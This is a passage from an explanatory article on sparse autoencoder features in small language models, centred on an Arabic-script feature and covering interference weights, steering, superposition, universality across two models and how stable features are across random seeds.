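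Another objection is that many of the logit weights may be side effects of other weights. Each of the 4,096 features has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, but these weights can't vary independently because they all pass through the 128 numbers of the residual stream. A change that raises the weights for Arabic tokens also slightly changes those for many unrelated tokens. Bricken and colleagues suspected that most of the large group of weights around zero are such side effects, which they call interference weights. Ideally, these would be exactly zero.

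*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduced the pattern in a network whose ideal weights were known. The network had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and recover each one, so the ideal weights connect each feature only to itself. To tell useful weights from interference, the researchers measured how the loss changed when they removed each weight. The histogram had the same shape as those from the language model, with a large group of interference weights around zero and a small group of useful ones to the right. In a second network trained from a different starting point, the useful weights were again clearly positive but the interference weights differed, much as in the comparison of Anthropic's two language models.

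Interference is enough to produce such a histogram in the toy model, but that doesn't prove it produced this one, particularly since Olah and colleagues stopped training early to get a closer match. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it. They also needed a more complicated network to reproduce the overlap seen for base64, where size alone can't separate useful weights from interference.

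That overlap is common in a real, if very small, language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They split it into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, then measured how much a connection changed the model's predictions and whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

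Two of their features are relevant to the Arabic example. One responds to Chinese text, and its largest logit weights are for the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. These weights improve the model's predictions and resemble those of A/1/3450. The other responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Those weights have little effect on the predictions or make them worse. A cluster of Arabic tokens with high logit weights is therefore not enough to show that a feature's function is to predict Arabic.

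A/1/3450 differs from the French feature in where it fires. Arabic tokens are almost never plausible after a French word, so a large weight towards them barely changes the prediction and training does little to correct it. A/1/3450 fires mostly within Arabic text, where those tokens are likely to come next, and ablation shows that its weights improve the predictions there. Turner and colleagues also found that the connections with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful, and that removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Their helpfulness measure takes little compute for connections that lead straight to the logits. Applied to A/1/3450, it would show which of its weights improve the predictions, including any in the group around zero.

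### Steering in larger models

Pinning is an early form of feature steering, which has proved less dependable in larger models than the Arabic example might suggest. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), where autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight way of retraining a model, once a supervised procedure had selected and labelled the features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening a coffee feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin",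 and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. Testing only prompts about drinks would have missed this, and the published pinning test of A/1/3450 used a single prompt and a single strength.

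## Why no single neuron shows the feature, and whether a second model has it

Some models contain neurons that respond to only one thing. An autoencoder can copy such a neuron by learning a decoder vector that points along it, but the resulting feature would add nothing to what the neuron already shows. Bricken and colleagues ran three tests to rule out the possibility that A/1/3450 is such a copy. They concluded that the feature is "effectively invisible" to anyone who studies the model one neuron at a time.

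### Three searches for an Arabic neuron

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the passages on which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script in only one neuron's list, which had one Arabic example, eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. A random draw of 10,240 tokens, the same number as the examples searched, would include about 13 in Arabic script. Arabic is therefore rarer among the neurons' strongest activations than in ordinary text. However, this search would miss a neuron that responded moderately to all Arabic text and more strongly to something else.

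The researchers next looked at the feature's decoder vector, which has length 1, so the squares of its 512 coefficients add up to 1. If the feature were a neuron, one coefficient would be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. If it drew on every neuron equally, each coefficient would have a magnitude of about 0.044. The vector has 27 coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, while a random direction would have about 12. The feature therefore depends on some neurons more than others, but on far more than one.

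The three largest coefficients are all negative. A neuron's activation can't fall below zero, but the decoder adds the feature vectors to a fixed offset, so a negative coefficient means the neuron is less active than it would otherwise be. Reading a neuron's top passages can't reveal these reductions, because those passages show only where the neuron is most active.

Most features seem to be spread out this way. An independent replication used another one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons. About 92% of the features, excluding a large group that almost never fired, had dense decoder vectors, in which the ten largest coefficients made up less than 35% of the squared length. A single neuron dominated about 4% of the vectors, and a small group of neurons dominated another 4%. Like the Arabic feature's vector, even the dense vectors were more uneven than random directions. The results did not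 rule out the possibility that training noise had spread the vectors out and that the ideal directions involve far fewer neurons.

Some of the coefficients may also have no effect on the model's output. The MLP block converts 512 neuron values into 128 numbers, so at least 384 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect downstream. Part of a decoder vector can lie in those dimensions.

The third test compared activations directly, because a feature with a long list of coefficients could still behave much like one neuron if most of the other contributions cancelled out. Over about 40 million tokens, the neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's is A/neurons/489. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Many of its highest logit weights are for Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights for Arabic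 tokens are only very slightly positive overall, and some are negative. The same neuron is also the closest match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1.

### How several languages can share neurons

Languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because they rarely occur together, which limits the harm from interference. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models using sets of features that could only be active one at a time. These features tended to interfere with each other, while features that always occurred together had perpendicular directions if there was room.

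An invented example shows how shared neurons can still identify a language exactly. Suppose that a model has four on/off neurons and each of six languages switches on a different pair:

| Language | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Russian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hebrew | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
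| Greek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hindi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron responds to three languages, so none is specific to Arabic. The last column still isolates Arabic by adding the two neurons that respond to it and subtracting a threshold, which excludes languages that activate only one of them. The autoencoder's encoder has the same form, with 512 neurons instead of four.

The scheme works only if the languages don't appear together. A passage that mixed Russian and Greek would switch on all four neurons, and the Arabic detector would output 1 even though the passage contained no Arabic.

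The example also shows why a neuron with a low correlation can still matter. Suppose Arabic makes up 1% of the text that activates neuron 1, and the neuron is off for most other text. The correlation between the neuron and Arabic would then be about $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, even though the neuron fires on every Arabic token and the detector can't work without it. Neuron 489 could therefore play a part in representing Arabic, although its low correlation makes it a poor indicator of Arabic by itself.

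### What the neuron tests leave open

A feature that no single neuron shows may still be easy to find with labelled data. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the neuron activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as Arabic and non-Arabic tokens. The encoder works in the same way, so a probe with its weights for A/1/3450 would detect Arabic exactly as well as the feature does. A probe trained to detect Arabic might do better, because its training would also cover "al-" and the first bytes of letters, which other features detect in the dictionary.

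The autoencoder's advantage is that it can find patterns without anyone specifying them first. Arabic script is an obvious pattern to test for, but few researchers would have trained a probe for base64 that encodes readable text, which has its own feature in the same run. The neuron tests support using the autoencoder to discover such patterns, but they don't show that it is the best way to detect a pattern someone already has in mind.

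The tests also don't prove that the model uses superposition. The six languages above are in superposition because there are more of them than neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and two languages. One language switches on both neurons, and the other switches on only neuron 1. Neuron 1 then responds to both languages, although there are as many neurons as features. Ordinary training can also favor a neuron that combines unrelated situations, as the earlier one-neuron calculation showed.

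Proving superposition requires evidence that the model represents more than 512 features. The autoencoder found more than 512, but the researchers chose its size, so the count is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. The neuron tests show only that the Arabic direction doesn't line up with any one neuron.

### The match in a second model

A/1/3450 might still be an accident of one training run. To test universality, the last of their five claims, Bricken and colleagues looked for a similar feature in their second model, B. They trained its autoencoder with the same settings as A's, but on activations from different tokens.

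To check whether the second model has the feature, the researchers ran both models on the same 40,960,000 tokens and looked for the feature in run B/1 whose activations correlated most with those of A/1/3450. They compared activations rather than the autoencoders' decoder vectors because a given neuron in one model has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in the other. The best match was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91, so either feature's activation accounts for about 83% of the variance in the other's.

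B/1/1334 also responds to Arabic script, and it is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. The weak activations of A/1/3450 are often on text that isn't Arabic script. This may be partly due to the particular training run, since a similar model and autoencoder produced fewer such activations. Ablating B/1/1334 has similar effects on predictions to ablating A/1/3450.

The Arabic script feature's match is closer than usual. The median correlation between a feature in run A/1 and its best match in B/1 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons. Features are considerably more reproducible than neurons, but many have no close counterpart. The researchers suggest that the two autoencoders may have split some broad features differently, or that the two models may have learned some different features.

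The logit weights of A/1/3450 and B/1/1334 agree much less, with a correlation of 0.23. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is interference weights, which differ between the models. Arabic tokens have high weights in both, but there are too few of them to dominate the correlation.

A simple calculation shows that this explanation is plausible. Suppose that 0.3% of tokens have a true weight of 10 in both models, that the rest have a true weight of zero, and that each model adds its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. The correlation is then

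$$\frac{0.003 \times 0.997 \times 10^2}{0.003 \times 0.997 \times 10^2 + 1} \approx 0.23$$

The numbers are invented to match the reported figure. They show that two features can favour exactly the same tokens and still have a correlation this low.

A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, from the same two runs, are a more extreme example. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predict the full stop that follows it. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both. Other tokens are already so unlikely after "pone" that their weights hardly affect the prediction.

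To emphasize the logit weights that matter, "Towards Monosemanticity" multiplies each feature's activation at a token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. It compares these scores between the two models over a random sample of text. Pairs of features with similar activations generally had similar scores, so features that fired on the same text usually helped predict the same tokens. The low correlation of 0.23 between the two features' logit weights is therefore weak evidence against the match.

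This evidence supports only a limited kind of universality, because the two models have the same design and learned from the same dataset. Bricken and colleagues call it the most minimal version one could hope for. They cite similar features reported by other researchers, including base64 neurons, a German detector and a French feature, to argue that many features are universal in a deeper sense. These reports make an Arabic feature in a very different model more likely, but they are not a test for one.

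### How much depends on the random seed

Autoencoders trained on the same language model can differ more than the Arabic match might suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. The figure for smaller autoencoders on Pythia 160M was 42%.

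They paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Matching every feature to its nearest neighbour instead made little difference. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared ones also had clear meanings, so a single run can miss features that another would find.

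These percentages don't apply directly to A/1/3450, because they depend heavily on the type and size of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller autoencoders and in those that use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as Anthropic's did. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, estimated how often each feature reappears across seeds. It called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On GPT-2, about 81% of features in a ReLU autoencoder were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In a TopK autoencoder, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations, the figures were 52% and 10%. However, the ReLU autoencoder reconstructed its input less accurately.

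The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a ReLU autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B recovered 28% of the larger run's features under a strict one-to-one test. With 50 million, it recovered 47%, although its reconstruction was already close to the larger run's. Anthropic's 8 billion training examples should therefore have helped, though this study varied the amount of data as well as the seed.

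Instability may arise partly because standard training lets a feature's encoder and decoder weights point in quite different directions. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forced the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every feature, and the resulting autoencoders agreed more across seeds. Anthropic's autoencoder had no such constraint.

A script is probably one of the easier features for autoencoders to find in two different models. Arabic letters form a well-defined set that other text rarely uses, and seeing one strongly changes what is likely to come next, so learning the pattern helps both models predict text. The script also has fewer sensible boundaries than a topic such as technical writing. The other worked examples fit this explanation. The best matches for DNA and Hebrew both have correlations of 0.92, while the match for base64, whose tokens also occur in ordinary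 text, is lower at 0.85. All four examples are well above the median, so they overstate how closely a typical feature matches its counterpart.

Some evidence suggests that A/1/3450 may be unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to be rare and to respond to surface details such as parts of words and punctuation. Arabic script is also a surface detail, and the specificity figures imply that A/1/3450 fires on at most about 0.16% of tokens. That is close to the average of 0.18% for unstable features in their main experiment, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But A/1/3450 fires on a wide range of Arabic tokens and has a clear effect on its model's predictions, whereas many of the unstable features were tied to a small set of tokens and, as a group, had little effect.

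The way Arabic is split among features may be less reproducible than the representation of the script as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divides that region differently. Another autoencoder could represent Arabic with a different set of features, perhaps without a separate one for "al-". The correlation of 0.91 suggests that the main feature has a close counterpart in the second model, but it doesn't show whether A/1/3134 and A/1/3399 have equally close ones.

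Even a close match doesn't guarantee that two features have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in models that process images. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its closest match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. The published ablations of A/1/3450 and B/1/1334 look alike on example passages, but Li's test would measure how similar they are. It could work across the two language models because both assign probabilities to the same set of tokens.
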